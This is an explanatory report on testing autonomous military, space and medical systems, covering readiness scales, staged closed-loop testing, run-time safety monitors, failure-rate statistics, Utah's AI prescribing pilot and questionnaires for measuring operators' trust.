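Level 4 uses a more detailed simulation that includes the contact forces between the two craft. Operators watch demonstrations and say what telemetry they would need to see. At level 5, the software runs in real time on a ground-based stand-in for the spacecraft, and operators work with it through an interface that displays its behaviour, the reasons for its decisions and its safety thresholds. Engineers also determine how much computing power, memory and data it needs. By level 6, the code meets every standard for flight software and runs on the actual spacecraft hardware, where testers give it both normal and abnormal inputs.

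At level 7 the satellite practises docking in orbit with a spacecraft simulated on a ground computer, so the two cannot collide. (The implementation entry for this level repeats level 3's wording about "early prototypes" of the software, presumably by mistake, since level 6 already requires flight-standard code.) At level 8 two real spacecraft carry out the approach, close manoeuvring and docking. Before each phase the chaser plans its actions and waits for permission. Operators then undock it and repeat the exercise from other angles and with light from other directions. Level 9 requires success on missions in more than one programme, with continuous monitoring for anomalies.

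The example lacks a criterion at the point that matters most for trust, when operators decide whether to let the chaser dock without asking permission. This is the decision a pilot or commander would most want a readiness scale to settle. At level 8, the chaser asks permission before every phase, and by level 9 it has a record of successful missions. Operators presumably stop requiring it to ask before docking somewhere in between, but no level specifies what evidence they need first.

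### Acceptance is not calibration

An operator can find a machine acceptable and understandable and still be wrong about how often it fails. Suppose the docking controller succeeds in 98 per cent of approaches in good light and 70 per cent with the sun in its camera. An operator who expects 95 per cent in both cases might accept it at every level, but would trust it far too much when the sun is in the camera. Another who expects 84 per cent in both would have the correct average if the two kinds of approach are equally common, but would trust the controller too little in good light and too much with the sun in its camera.

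Hobbs and colleagues call calibration "paramount" and warn against both overtrust and undertrust. Comparing a project's scores on the two axes is a rough check for each. But both scores could be 8 while every operator overtrusts the controller in bad light, because neither score measures how well an operator's expectations match what the controller does.

The levels contain no numbers either, so "acceptable" could mean one failure in ten or one in ten thousand, depending on who judges. The omission is partly excusable because a mission to refuel a cheap satellite can tolerate more failures than one with a crew aboard, but the scale could still require each mission to state its own figure.

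Level 9 requires universal acceptance, but a complacent community would give that to a mediocre machine as readily as a well-calibrated one would to an excellent machine. In the docking example, operators at level 9 request the controller as well as accept it. An operator who objects after noticing a real flaw may be the best calibrated of the group, but the objection keeps the project off the top level and gives a manager a reason to persuade that operator to drop it. The example also drops the word "understandable" from all nine trust levels, which suggests how easily a project could reduce the test to whether people like the system.

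A machine can score high without being a teammate. The automatic ground-collision system on a fighter could probably reach 9 on both axes, because a pilot can understand and approve of it even if it never adapts to the pilot's plans. The operations strand covers interfaces and whether people can direct the software, but no level requires the software to change its own plan when a partner changes theirs, or to question a bad order.

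### What a calibration requirement could look like

The following requirement for trust levels 6 to 8 is an original proposal and is not part of the published scale. Its numbers are illustrative.

Level 6 would test operators' forecasts. Before each run on the flight hardware, operators would see the starting conditions and state the chance that the controller will dock within its limits. Testers would group the runs by condition and compare each operator's average forecast in each group with the controller's success rate there. To pass, an operator would have to be within 10 percentage points of the success rate in every group. Someone who always answered 84 per cent would fail in both kinds of light. About twenty runs per operator are too few to measure the success rate that precisely, so testers would have to estimate it from a much larger set of simulated runs, after checking the simulator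 against the hardware.

Level 7 would test reliance, because people don't always act on their forecasts. Operators would supervise approaches in orbit to a simulated target and could halt any of them. Testers would plant faults in some approaches, then count the faulty approaches that operators let continue and the sound ones that they stopped. Both counts need a limit, or an operator could pass by halting everything. If the limit for missed faults is 5 per cent, twelve operators who each face five faults and catch them all would just meet it with the usual 95 per cent confidence. A single miss would raise the number of faults needed from 59 to 93. These figures treat the faults as independent, which is optimistic when the operators have all had the same training.

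Level 8 would test whether operators' trust adjusts when the machine changes. The testers would repeat both measurements across all task conditions, including those that cause errors, then install an update that raises success in bad light from 70 to 90 per cent. After a briefing and some practice, operators' forecasts should rise for bad light and stay the same for other conditions. The testers would also install an update that makes the machine worse at something.

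All this would cost more than asking operators whether they are satisfied. Forecasting before every run may also make operators think harder than they would on an ordinary shift, so the level 6 result would probably overstate how well they usually perform.

### What testers found missing

Complaints that testing neglects the operator predate the scale. In January 2021 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), at the University of Maryland, held a one-day workshop on operational testing of AI for academics and industry professionals. According to ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, participants thought the greatest challenge was a lack of consideration for the human side of the system. Developers often treated the operator as an afterthought or as something that held the machine back.

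ARLIS drew nine recommendations from the discussion, five of them about how to test. Testers should evaluate the human and the machine as one system, and measure what matters to the mission even when speed and precision are easier to measure. They should keep testing throughout a system's life, match test conditions to those of use, and simulate operators as well as machines to explore cases that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise notes that technical measures may not correlate with performance in operations.

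The other four recommendations concern trust and adoption. Programmes should have a process for deciding which jobs suit AI, tell users plainly where it is weak, and design it with users from the beginning. They should also develop certification and assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is fit for a stated use. On the choice of jobs, ARLIS warns that autonomy often adds to an operator's workload, because the operator has to supervise and correct the machine while taking on extra tasks that others assume the operator now has time to do.

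The ARLIS report gives the example of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which tried several times to automate the planning of air operations. The Air Force programme that was supposed to use the tools never adopted them. One of the main concerns was reportedly that operators did not understand or trust the plans. ARLIS calls this anecdotal, and the operators might have been right to distrust the plans.

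ARLIS sums up its recommendations as a move from a "test mindset", focused on checking a machine against its specifications, to a "readiness mindset", focused on how the person and machine perform together in the field. It leaves open the ethics of machines that act faster than people can, including who is responsible when they do harm. The recommendations are the opinions of panellists at a single event, and ARLIS does this kind of research for the government, so it had some interest in concluding that more was needed. But later official documents repeat much of the diagnosis.

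### What the Defense Department requires

According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, the department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while its guidebooks explain how. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, is the binding document for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires each programme's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Test agencies must evaluate how far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission.

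Those requirements come close to requiring calibrated trust, because a user who can predict a machine's failures knows when not to rely on it. The requirement that deals with trust most directly, to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", is weaker because an overtrusting crew would easily satisfy it. The manual sets no pass mark for any of these requirements.

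As issued, it also does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the Department of Defense intends to update it when test procedures for them mature. For now, it does not cover the docking controller or a software agent built on a language model. Such systems are among the most likely to be given a goal and left to work out the steps, so the rules provide the least coverage for the systems a programme is most likely to want as near-peers.

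The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in September, gives developmental testers guidance on machines that act physically in the world. It follows a companion guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), also from the department. The September guidebook is advice, "not a directive". It separates trust from trustworthiness, which it says testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system must first of all perform well. It must also be safe, secure, reliable and understandable, report problems it cannot handle, and remain under human control if it fails in any of these respects.

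The Department of Defense concedes that its models and measures of teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Current metrics rely on single-use test cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners. The guidebook recommends going beyond questionnaires to measure whether each partner knows its role, understands the situation and passes on information in time, and whether the team still performs well when operators are tired or overloaded. The stated aim is "appropriately calibrated trust", but there is no procedure for deciding when a team has reached it. Nearly five years after the Maryland workshop, its main complaint has official backing, but testers still lack most of the tools to act on it.

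The guidebook's most useful idea for granting trust is task-based certification, in which testers certify a machine for particular tasks and withhold certification where the evidence is insufficient. Armed forces qualify people step by step during training in much the same way. A drone might qualify to search for aircraft well before it qualifies to escort an F-22. This approach suits trust better than a single readiness level because trustworthiness depends on the task. The guidebook acknowledges that judging complex decisions will involve some subjectivity.

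It also gives a reason to be wary of numerical thresholds. Its discussion of policy cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and recommends specifying outcomes and processes instead. The same objection applies to the calibration limits proposed above. If a programme knew that its operators had to catch 59 planted faults, it could drill them on those faults until they passed. Testers could reduce this problem by changing the faults each time and keeping them secret, just as the manual already requires some test data to be kept from developers.

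### Fewer people to check

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the armed services. Five months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons.

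The Institute for Defense Analyses, whose researchers wrote the three conditions for a machine teammate, also lost its work for the office, CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. The stoppage disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

Some posts have since come back. GAO counted 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Over roughly the same period, the office cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons. That still leaves almost four programmes per civilian post, up from about three. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that the loss of expertise made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

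Meanwhile, the pressure to move quickly has grown. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first warfighting force" and adopt AI at wartime speed. The manual still requires every programme it covers to plan how it will evaluate human-machine teaming. But its procedures for the test office to review and approve those plans apply to programmes on the oversight list, which is now about a third shorter.

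## Staged technical tests from simulation to supervised use

A test office can only review the evidence a programme brings to it, and engineers gather most of that evidence before any crew works with the machine. They usually start with software on an ordinary computer and add real parts one at a time. Each stage tends to cost more per trial than the one before, so engineers try to find each fault at the cheapest stage that can expose it.

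### Why the loop has to be closed

Spacecraft engineers have often tested flight software by feeding it recorded data and checking that it runs correctly on the flight computer. In their 2026 framework for spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues argue that software that makes its own decisions needs more testing than this. Recorded measurements stay the same whatever the software does. In orbit, a controller that turns a satellite too far gets a sensor reading that reflects the overshoot, and has to correct it. If it overcorrects every time, the swings can grow until the satellite tumbles, which a test on recorded data would never show.

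In a closed-loop test, each decision the machine makes changes its next sensor readings. For satellite software, a simulator repeatedly takes a command, calculates how the satellite would move, and sends back the matching readings. The same method suits a drone that has to escort an F-22. Testers can use recorded flights to check whether the drone detects the fighter's turns, but they need a closed loop to find out whether it then turns slightly late, falls behind, and loses the fighter from its camera's view.

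### From textbook equations to moving hardware

The first simulations use simple equations of motion. They run fast enough for engineers to try thousands of starting conditions, or to use adaptive stress testing, in which an algorithm steers the simulation toward failures. Hobbs and colleagues want the controller to pass basic checks before engineers move to more realistic simulations, though it does not have to be perfect yet. Engineers also use this stage to refine their measures of success. More detailed simulations follow, with models that engineers have checked against data from the spacecraft. These start to show how subsystems interfere with each other, for example when a controller commands a faster turn than the satellite can make.

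In processor-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the flight computer while everything else is still simulated. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real sensors, actuators or control electronics. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, a control board drives reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn a satellite. The board sends data to a simulator, which calculates where the satellite would be pointing. Testers can also simulate a broken sensor or wheel at this stage, although the team had not yet done so.

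Robotic emulation replaces some of the calculated motion with physical motion and gives cameras a real object to photograph. A mock satellite can turn on an air bearing with very little friction, or ride on a robotic arm or small drone that follows a simulated orbit. The laboratory path is often scaled down so that one metre represents a kilometre in space. At that scale, a one-centimetre wobble in the arm becomes a ten-metre error in the simulated orbit, so the software must handle far more noise than it probably would in flight.

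Engineers cannot test some systems under fully realistic conditions before the mission. NASA's Perseverance rover used camera images to steer toward its landing site on Mars in 2021. According to the 2022 readiness-scale paper by Hobbs and colleagues, engineers tested that system on images from earlier Mars landings, then on data from a sounding rocket, on helicopter flights over varied terrain, and on a rocket that takes off and lands vertically. Each test reproduced a different part of the landing. The rover landed within five metres of its target.

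### A satellite that had to avoid the Sun

Hobbs and colleagues followed most of this sequence with a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that controlled where a CubeSat pointed. A CubeSat is a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a set direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It chose a series of orientations, called waypoints, and the satellite's own control system carried out the turns.

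| Stage | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook simulation | Thousands | Training, then a systematic search for failures |
| More detailed simulation | No figure given | More confidence in the controller |
| Flight processor in the loop | 10 | Two defects found |
| Hardware in the loop | 8 | Close match to the later flight, no specific defect named |
| Robotic emulation | None | Skipped, mainly because the trial did not involve sensing and perception |
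| Orbit | No figure given | Sun limit held throughout, pointing requirement lost partway |

Both named defects emerged at the processor stage. The network was issuing commands so often that the satellite had no time to settle between turns, and there was an error in the waypoint calculation. Only a closed loop can expose the first kind of fault, because it lies in how the satellite responds to one command before the next arrives. Ground testing as a whole turned up "design and integration issues", but without a list of them it is hard to say what the eight hardware runs added. For future missions, the team recommends saving hardware tests for high-risk scenarios and final designs, which suggests that they learned less from those runs than from the processor runs.

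In orbit the satellite behaved much as it had on the ground. Its orientation mostly stayed within five degrees of the simulation, and the difference was largest while the satellite was settling after big turns. The engineers made this comparison after the flight by rerunning the ground tests with the flight's actual starting conditions, because nobody can know a satellite's exact state days in advance. The match shows that the simulators reproduce the physics once they have the right starting point, but it is weaker evidence that the engineers could have forecast the flight. A harder test would be to publish a range of expected behaviour beforehand and count how many flights fall inside it.

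At about 1,250 seconds the sensor drifted more than 30 degrees from its set direction because the satellite was turning away from the Sun. This was the right choice. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of its set direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun, and it can't do both if the Sun comes within 15 degrees of that direction. A tester who scored only pointing would have recorded a failure, even though the satellite met the Sun avoidance requirement. People have to decide which requirement takes priority before the test, or they will be tempted to pick whichever one the machine met.

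The satellite trial also tested a "watchdog" called BetterNet, a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the controller will keep meeting its requirements. Its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the pointing requirement failed. That would give an operator useful warning if the satellite was in contact with the ground. But one correct warning doesn't show how often the watchdog raises false alarms. BetterNet also rated the flight as similar to the simulations used to build it, so the result can't establish how well it works in unfamiliar conditions, where operators would need it most.

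### Real spacecraft that act as if they were close

Unlike a satellite turning in place, two satellites that approach each other can collide. For such cases, Hobbs and colleagues recommend live-virtual-constructive testing, a method borrowed from uncrewed aircraft. In their usage, a constructive spacecraft exists only in a computer simulation. A virtual one is a physical stand-in on the ground, such as a mock satellite on an air bearing. A live one is a real spacecraft in orbit.

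Testers first check the idea with two constructive spacecraft, then use ground stand-ins to test how the two interact. Next, a live spacecraft manoeuvres around a partner on the ground, as in level 7 of the docking example. The YFQ-44A's shot at a digital target was a similar mixed test.

The next step is "live with live-offset". For example, two real spacecraft stay 50 kilometres apart while their software acts as if they were one kilometre apart. If one makes a manoeuvre that would have caused a collision, testers see the collision in the data and both spacecraft survive. The two spacecraft actually approach each other only after enough of these trials.

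The offset tests real thrusters, delays and communication between the two craft. It probably tests close-range sensing much less well, because a camera that should be looking at a satellite one kilometre away sees only a distant speck, and engineers have to supply the missing view artificially. It also can't show what happens on contact, so docking still needs evidence from ground facilities that reproduce contact between objects that move with almost no friction.

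### Limiting the harm a trial can do

Run-time assurance, which the docking example needed from level 3, also makes live trials safer. A monitor sits between the controller and the vehicle and changes or replaces only the commands that would break a limit. Some monitors check a formula, such as whether the sensor is at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When engineers cannot write the limit as a formula, the monitor can predict the vehicle's path and check that it stays safe.

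The monitor can intervene in two ways. Suppose a docking controller commands an approach at 0.5 metres per second when the limit is 0.1. A switching monitor would hand control to a backup, which might move the spacecraft away. A filtering monitor changes the command as little as possible, so it would slow the approach to the limit and let the trial continue. Hobbs and colleagues point out that filtering makes better use of a short test window and lets testers study the controller near its limits, where the data are most useful.

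A monitor protects a vehicle only if the backup it triggers is safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe software on NASA's Curiosity rover that checks the rover's condition eight times a second during a drive and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. Stopping is safe for most rovers on most ground. A drone flying beside an F-22 cannot stop, so its backup has to fly it clear of the other aircraft, and testers have to examine that backup as carefully as the controller.

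The monitor also needs access to the right commands. Different vendors may build different layers of a control system, so testers may have access only to the waypoints. A monitor that can change only waypoints can redirect the vehicle but cannot directly limit its speed or torque. Hobbs and colleagues say that such monitors tend to intervene unnecessarily.

The researchers left the results for their own satellite's safety monitor to a later paper. Those results matter for judging the network, because a monitor can hide a controller's mistakes by correcting them. A flight without a violation could mean that the network never came near a limit or that the monitor intervened twenty times. Testers should therefore count each intervention as a failure of the controller, even though the combined system stayed safe.

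### Letting the machine propose before it acts

People can also limit harm by restricting what they let the machine do. Engineers did this with AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for Mars rovers to study. They first sent it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years after the rover landed. Its primary mission was over, so the team could accept more risk. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the team let AEGIS work through more and more of the steps of planning an observation, while operators checked its choices, before letting it make an observation. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and the software is part of Perseverance's primary mission.

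A stage in which the machine only proposes actions is inexpensive and safe, but it is an open-loop test. The proposals change nothing, so testers only see how the machine responds to situations produced by human decisions. This hardly mattered for AEGIS, because photographing a rock doesn't change the scene, but it would matter a great deal for the escort drone. If a person flies the drone while its software suggests turns, the person keeps it in a good position and the software never has to recover from its own mistakes. Even a long record of good suggestions would therefore leave the software's ability to fly the drone on its own largely untested.

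Operators can then give the machine easy tasks and move on to harder ones. The European Space Agency tested an autonomous rover in Chile's Atacama Desert to prepare for a Mars mission. As the autonomy performed as expected over several days, the operations team came to trust it and gave it higher-level tasks in increasingly complex operations. But several days is a small sample, and the team would probably have gained just as much confidence in a less reliable rover that happened to have a good week. The trials show that staged delegation builds trust, but not whether the team's trust matched the rover's reliability.

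### Utah's prescribing pilot

A medical pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 has explicit conditions for moving from one stage to the next. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state approved Nolla Health's software to write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. The patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone. The software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

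For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The software then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, up to 500 patients. In the last stage, a physician reviews only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of that sample, but ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising to review 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

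The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Moving on requires 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol, so the company cannot loosen the rules by itself. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also requires a company to give the state a demonstration version to test and attack before launch.

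The agreement figure may overstate the software's performance, because physicians in the first stage review a prescription the software has already written. A physician who would have chosen a different cream may still approve a reasonable one, or may defer to the software. Nolla could check this by having some physicians prescribe before they see the software's answer. The sampling stage can miss rare errors. If five prescriptions out of 1,000 in a month are wrong, a random 10 per cent sample has only a 41 per cent chance of including any of them, so the pilot relies on patients to report the rest.

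Even when conditions are clear, regulators may disagree about who should apply them. Utah's medical licensing board challenged a separate pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board considered itself best placed to judge whether renewals met the standard of care, but the state's AI office found that the pilot was operating safely and declined to suspend it.

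### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a machine has a true failure rate of p and goes through n independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, so that any higher rate would make a clean record an unlikely piece of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. A hundred clean trials therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, and 500 lower that bound to about 0.6 per cent. Testers need about 30,000 clean trials to support the claim that the rate is below one in 10,000.

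In Utah, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would therefore still be compatible with one such event in every 170 patients or so. The true rate is presumably much lower, but that presumption is based on what doctors already know about acne creams. The first 100 patients also provide weaker evidence about the software acting alone, because a physician could have stopped a harmful prescription. The 95 per cent agreement condition is looser still. If physicians disagree with exactly five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10 per cent.

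Even if all eight of the satellite's hardware runs had been flawless, they could not have ruled out a failure rate of 31 per cent. Its thousands of simulated runs could support a far lower failure rate, but only for the simulated satellite. A drone flying two sorties a day would take 41 years to complete 30,000. A fleet of 500 could complete them in a month, but only after the Air Force had bought the drones and put them to use.

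The formula also holds only if the trials come from the same conditions as future use. Suppose the docking controller completes 100 approaches without failure, 90 in good light and ten with the sun in its camera. The bound of 3 per cent applies only if future missions have the same mix of light. For approaches into the sun, ten trials without failure give a bound of 26 per cent. In war the mix will almost certainly change, because an enemy who learns of the weakness will attack out of the sun.

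Test trials may also not be independent. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so repeating one simulated approach a thousand times counts as a single trial. Copies of a machine are not independent either. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Losing one drone per hundred flights might be tolerable if the losses were spread out, but not if a hundred drones were lost on the same day.

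The formula fails more completely after a software update, because the new version is a different machine that has not been through any trials. Engineers can rerun old tests to check that the update has not broken anything, but they cannot simply count the old version's trials towards the new one. On one readiness scale for machine learning, summarised by Hobbs and colleagues, a system in service drops from level 9 to level 7 after any change. If a drone got new software every month, it would never reach 30,000 sorties on one version. A machine that learns in service changes even more often. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that testers might let it learn but stop it from acting on what it has learned until someone has examined the changes.

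### Too many situations to test

Sparrow and colleagues argue that more trials would not solve the problem because the number of possible situations grows too fast. Engineers can test an anti-lock brake thoroughly because it compares a simple reading with a threshold, but an autonomous drone combines many sensor readings with its memory, its mission and a range of possible actions. If only 20 features of a situation matter and each can take five values, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and a computer simulating a thousand every second would need about 3,000 years to get through them. Each combination describes only a single moment, whereas a closed-loop test has to follow a sequence of moments.

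Testers can't easily draw a representative random sample of combinations, as opinion pollsters do with people, because nobody knows how often a drone will meet each one, even without an enemy who tries to create the worst ones. Combinatorial testing, which Hobbs and colleagues used on the satellite controller, can make the search for failures more efficient. It can cover every pair of settings in the 20-feature example in fewer than 100 runs, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when four particular settings combine. Finding failures this way also doesn't tell testers how often those failures will happen in service.

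Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to look inside the machine and find out why it fails. They use the example of a radar that picks out moving targets. Three kinds of failure would all appear in a test report as a missed target, but each calls for a different response. If the radar misses a fast target, something is broken and engineers should fix it. If it misses a slow one, they can lower its threshold, but it will then raise more false alarms. A stationary target may look exactly like its background, in which case no software change will help and operators need to know that.

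This kind of evidence can go into an assurance case, which breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Armed forces already rely on such arguments where testing alone cannot work. For example, they field systems that contain explosives after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Showing this through testing would take at least three million trials without a failure.

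An assurance case can support a claim of a very low failure rate with fewer trials by combining independent protections. Suppose a controller makes 299 approaches without breaking a limit, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. The safety monitor then stops all 299 dangerous commands that testers feed it, which gives the same bound for the monitor. If the two fail independently, and real dangerous commands resemble the test commands, the chance that a dangerous command gets through on any approach is below one in 10,000. This takes 598 trials instead of 30,000, but confidence in the combined figure is only 90 per cent because either bound could be wrong.

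The calculation depends on the protections being independent, so reviewers should look hardest for anything they share. If the controller and the monitor both read the same Sun sensor, one broken sensor defeats both. In the satellite trial, the processor tests and the watchdog both drew on simulations of the same vehicle, so a mistake in the vehicle model could have undermined both. An assurance case for a drone would probably also count the pilot as a protection, on the assumption that the pilot will notice a bad manoeuvre and take over in time. Simulated flights without a pilot cannot support that claim, however many are run.

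## Measuring trust by questionnaire, behaviour and body signals

If an assurance case depends on a pilot catching a drone's mistakes, it must include evidence about the pilot, including how much the pilot trusts the drone. Trust can't be observed directly, so testers ask pilots about it, watch their behaviour, study their messages or record signals from their bodies. These methods can give different results for the same person on the same day.

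### Three questionnaires

Razin and Alexander cite a review by Razin and Feigh that found more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Reports of high trust from two test programmes can therefore mean different things.

The most popular questionnaire is the Jian scale, which appeared in a journal in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers built it from people's judgements of words rather than from a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which words had to do with trust. Then 120 students rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, and another 30 people compared 30 of those words in pairs. The researchers sorted similar words into 12 groups and wrote one statement for each.

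Users rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the user is wary of it. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable. To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12.

Nobody in these studies had to use a machine. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making an automated system worse and seeing whether people relied on it less and gave it lower ratings. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) found it unclear whether anyone had tested the 12 statements themselves during development, rather than just the words they were based on.

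The reviewers also noticed that the word groups seem to match the data on trust between people, and the diagrams in the 1998 report support this observation. "Honor" and "integrity" are neighbours in the diagram for people but not in the one for machines, yet the machine scale combines them in a statement about the system's integrity. Either the diagrams are mislabelled or the standard questionnaire on trust in machines is partly based on how people think about each other.

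The scale may also overstate trust. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original version skews toward positive ratings. A crew's average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence of trust by itself, but it is more informative if the same crew gave another machine a 3.

On Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016), people state what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be dependable or malfunction. The full version has 40 items, including whether the robot will be friendly, supportive or "considered part of the team". A short version has 14 items. Reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) could identify only 11 of them in Schaefer's paper, but *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) lists all 14. Most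 concern performance, such as whether the robot will act consistently and follow directions, so the short version leaves out much of what might distinguish a near-peer partner from a reliable tool.

Answers given as percentages make calibration easier to measure, because testers can compare some of them with the machine's record. If an operator expects a robot to function successfully 90 per cent of the time and it does so 75 per cent of the time, the operator overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. Testers cannot make this comparison with a rating of 6 out of 7 for "dependable".

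Scores from different studies may still not be comparable. Mangalindan and colleagues describe reversing the three negative items by giving them a minus sign, which makes the highest possible score about 79. Subtracting each negative answer from 100 instead would raise every score by about 21 points, for a maximum of 100.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, has only nine statements, which users rate from 1 to 7. Four cover how well users understand what the system should do, what it can do, where its limits are and how it carries out tasks. The other five cover the system's performance, such as whether it is consistent, helps users reach their goals and rarely surprises them. Wojton, Porter and colleagues, who published the test in 2020, tried it on separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. The answers formed the same two groups in both samples, and TOAST scores predicted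 scores on related constructs.

People who misunderstand a system may be sure that they understand it, so their ratings on the TOAST statements about understanding can be misleading. A tester can check these ratings by asking operators to name the system's limits. If an operator gives a 7 for understanding the limits but cannot name any, that is a warning sign the tester would miss by looking only at the TOAST score.

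### One score or several

Researchers use factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together. If they all do, one score is enough. If they form separate groups, called factors, an average can hide the most important difference.

Suppose one operator gives a drone 7 on every TOAST statement about understanding and 3 on every one about performance. Another gives it 2 for understanding and 7 for performance. Both average 4.8. The first operator knows the drone well but has little confidence in it. A tester should worry about the second, who has great confidence in a drone they don't understand.

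Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so one scale can cover both. When people rated words, those that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of about −0.95. But this result concerns the meanings of words, and an operator might well find a drone reliable and still be wary of what it will do in bad weather. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) ran a factor analysis of answers to the Jian scale, then used separate factors for trust and distrust to reanalyse data on trust in machines.

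However, separate factors don't prove that people have two separate attitudes. The distrust statements are also the negatively worded ones, and people who answer quickly tend to agree with whatever they read. Someone who marks 6 for all 12 Jian statements has called the system both dependable and deceptive. Reverse-scoring the distrust statements gives an overall average of 4.3, which looks like a moderate opinion but probably doesn't reflect any opinion.

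### When to ask, and how often

A questionnaire before the first session measures expectations, and one at the end measures what people remember. A failure in the last five minutes may affect the final answers more than the three good hours before it. To track changes in trust, testers have to ask repeatedly, but using the 40-item Schaefer scale after each of five missions would require 200 answers from every operator. Tired operators rush their answers, and the questions interrupt the work testers came to observe.

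Mangalindan and colleagues asked for a single rating of trust, from 0 to 10, each time a robot finished clearing a shelf. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked people to report only whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each change counted as five percentage points, and the simulation paused if someone had reported nothing for 45 seconds. This gives a nearly continuous record, but the record depends on the starting value. Williams and colleagues took that value from Schaefer's 14 items, leaving out any that a participant marked as not applicable. Anyone who marked all 14 that way started at 50 per cent, so the starting value doesn't distinguish having no opinion from half trusting the machine.

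Researchers can easily pause a simulator session to give a questionnaire, which is impossible in a dogfight. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, a 2024 review, notes that ways of measuring trust have multiplied over the past decade, but that researchers have given little thought to how well these measures work in operational settings.

### Following, overriding and checking

Testers can look for evidence of trust in a crew's behaviour, without asking questions. They can measure how often the crew accepts a machine's advice, how often it overrides the advice, how quickly it takes back control and how often it checks what the machine is doing. Each of these can have causes other than trust or distrust. A pilot who takes over from a drone may distrust it or may need to practise, and one who checks it every ten seconds may just be following a procedure.

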